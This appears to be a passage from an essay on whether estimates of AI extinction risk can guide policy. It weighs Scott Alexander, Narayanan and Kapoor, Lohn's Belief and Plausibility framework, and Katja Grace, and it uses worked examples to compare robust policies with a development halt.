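Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues more generally that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes and needn't show how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin we know is biased if we don't know which side it favours. We can ask separately how much evidence is behind the 50%. Alexander adds that a good forecaster's numbers are useful, because an oil trader who relied on them would make better decisions than one who picked numbers at random.

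Alexander is right that people can always state a probability. But his evidence that the numbers are useful comes from questions such as impeachments, where forecasters have long records. And when people know almost nothing, the number depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Someone who considers only "extinction" and "no extinction" might start at 50% for extinction, but at a third if she adds "a disaster that people survive". Alexander would answer that nobody is this ignorant, since we know that most technologies don't destroy the world. That lowers everyone's estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much.

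Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and claim only that the probability estimates for AI extinction are too poorly supported to justify a law.

### Waiting also depends on a forecast

A minister who waits for better evidence is relying on a warning that comes before serious damage and leaves time to act. Irving's title says the answers will not come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late.

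Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate this risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor later gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). For example, if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. The argument is sensible, but it is a deduction about an unprecedented situation, and they reject such deductions when others use them to predict extinction.

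Their case for calm also includes forecasts that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, some of their predictions on these two subjects have already failed or soon will.

Another reader's comment raises a problem for both sides. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out is low partly because we would try to deflect it, so a minister who cancelled the deflection programme because the risk was low would increase the risk. An estimate of extinction from AI likewise includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Even if Irving's 50% were correct, it wouldn't show how much a particular law would help. To judge that, the minister needs one estimate of the risk with the law and another without it.

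Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers to the objection that waiting also relies on a forecast. First, governments are considering limits on people's freedom because of high estimates of risk, so the burden is on those who want the limits to justify the estimates. Second, governments can act without choosing an estimate by adopting policies that help whether the risk is large or small.

### Belief and plausibility

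Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep numerical forecasts but ask forecasters for more numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to separate randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three could be anything.

Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an outcome its Belief. Only one of the die's six sides definitely has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. An outcome's Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. The true chance is 1/6 if none of the three unseen sides has a star and 4/6 if all of them do. Belief and Plausibility are therefore the lower and upper bounds on the chance of a star, and the gap between them comes entirely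 from not knowing what is on the unseen sides.

In general, let C be the evidence for a catastrophe, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{Belief}=C,\qquad \text{Plausibility}=1-N=C+I,\qquad \text{Probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

For the die, this probability is 1/3, the share of the sides you have seen that have a star. Another reasonable answer is 5/12, or about 42%, which you would get if you thought each unseen side was equally likely to have a star or not.

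Lohn uses these quantities to show how much a single probability can hide. Suppose one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. They might agree completely about the evidence that a catastrophe will happen:

| Group | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
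| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two groups disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is. If they realized this, they could stop arguing about the case for it. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Alexander has little reason to object, since he invites people to ask how much a forecaster knows.

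But the concerned group has almost no evidence for its 25%. If its members gave the two outcomes equal probability because they knew so little, as one might with the unseen sides of the die, they would say 50%.

Combining experts' forecasts is harder still. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the other weights, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and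 a Plausibility of 32%.

So the same two experts can support a Belief of 32%, 4% or 3%, depending on what they meant and which rule the analyst prefers. The 4% is lower than either expert's own figure because each adds independent evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer. But Lohn warns that when experts contradict each other, Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability. Both rules also assume independent evidence, which AI experts mostly lack. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging instead. He admits that experts will find the strength of evidence as hard to judge as a probability, and that ministers should be just as sceptical of the answers.

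### Policies that suit many forecasts

A minister cannot decide what to do from a range of 3% to 32%. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend robustness, which means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on AI risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add better computer security for schools, hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

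This example uses invented numbers to show what the approach can and can't do. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. Better defences would cut the loss by 30%. They would also prevent enough ordinary cyberattacks to save the country $2 billion more than the defences cost. Halting AI development would cost $60 billion and cut the expected loss by 90%. The table gives the expected cost of each policy in billions of dollars.

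| Chance of disaster | Do nothing | Better defences | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | −1.9 | 60 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 61 |
| 10% | 100 | 68 | 70 |
| 25% | 250 | 173 | 85 |

Improving defences is better than doing nothing at any level of risk, so the minister can do it without first agreeing on the probability. But if the risk is above about 10%, a halt is better still. If he rejects a halt because of its expected cost, he is acting as if the risk were below about 10%, even if he never states a number.

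He might try to avoid this by working out the most that each policy could cost above the best available policy, then choosing the one with the smallest maximum. If he considers risks up to 15%, this rule favours better defences. If he considers risks up to 25%, it favours a halt, because better defences could cost up to $88 billion more than a halt, while a halt could cost at most $62 billion more than better defences. The choice now depends on the highest risk he is willing to consider, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the probability itself.

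Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows whether a halt would reduce the loss by 90% or increase it. That is a fair criticism of the table, but it also applies to some of their own proposals. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage openly available models and competition between developers. Because they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, the policy isn't robust by their own definition.

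### What a government owes those it burdens

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out stronger measures. They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary, and each makes it harder to justify. The intervention may restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet. It may restrict people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. Or it may bypass the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order that banned the release of any system with a month-long horizon would have all three features. The auditing rule would be precautionary too, but parliament would have passed it and it would restrict people only slightly.

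They support this with the history of encryption. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and later governments lifted the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The case shows that precaution can do harm, but not that it usually does.

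Their principle would be too strict if it forbade every policy that a reasonable person could reject. When a government evacuates a town near a volcano, some reasonable residents will think the danger is exaggerated. Most people would still accept the evacuation, because it is temporary and the volcanologists can show what they measured. So the principle works better if it requires better reasons for heavier and longer burdens.

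A deeper objection is that although restrictions burden companies and their customers, leaving companies free to develop AI burdens everyone else if AI is dangerous. Those people could also demand reasons, and a minister can't prove to them that the risk is small. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, takes nearly the opposite view to Narayanan and Kapoor. She thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less damage than regulating it too little, and that people who stopped AI development would probably not keep it stopped for an extremely long time.

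Alexander thinks that when Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, the number is evidence because it reflects arguments that convinced an expert, just as agreement among climatologists reflects the arguments that convinced them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the number shouldn't influence policy until the arguments themselves can justify it. The comparison with climatologists is the weak point in Alexander's case, because climatologists have tested their models against measurements.

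Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters behind AI 2027 mostly about what AI will do. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even self-improving systems would face obstacles outside the technology, such as the time organisations take to adopt it.

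Narayanan and Kapoor, however, would still disagree with Grace even if they all agreed about the evidence. Suppose they all accepted that nobody can narrow the risk beyond a range from one in a million to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose a halt, because a citizen could reasonably believe the lower figure, and the state would be limiting her freedom without a reason she has to accept. Grace could still support a halt, because no one can rule out the higher figure and the people at risk never agreed to bear the risk. They disagree about who has to prove their case, and a better forecast would settle that only if it were good enough to convince nearly everyone.

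Some policies burden people so little that a forecast's weak justification hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people on both sides of the debate already support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on these measures when they wrote.
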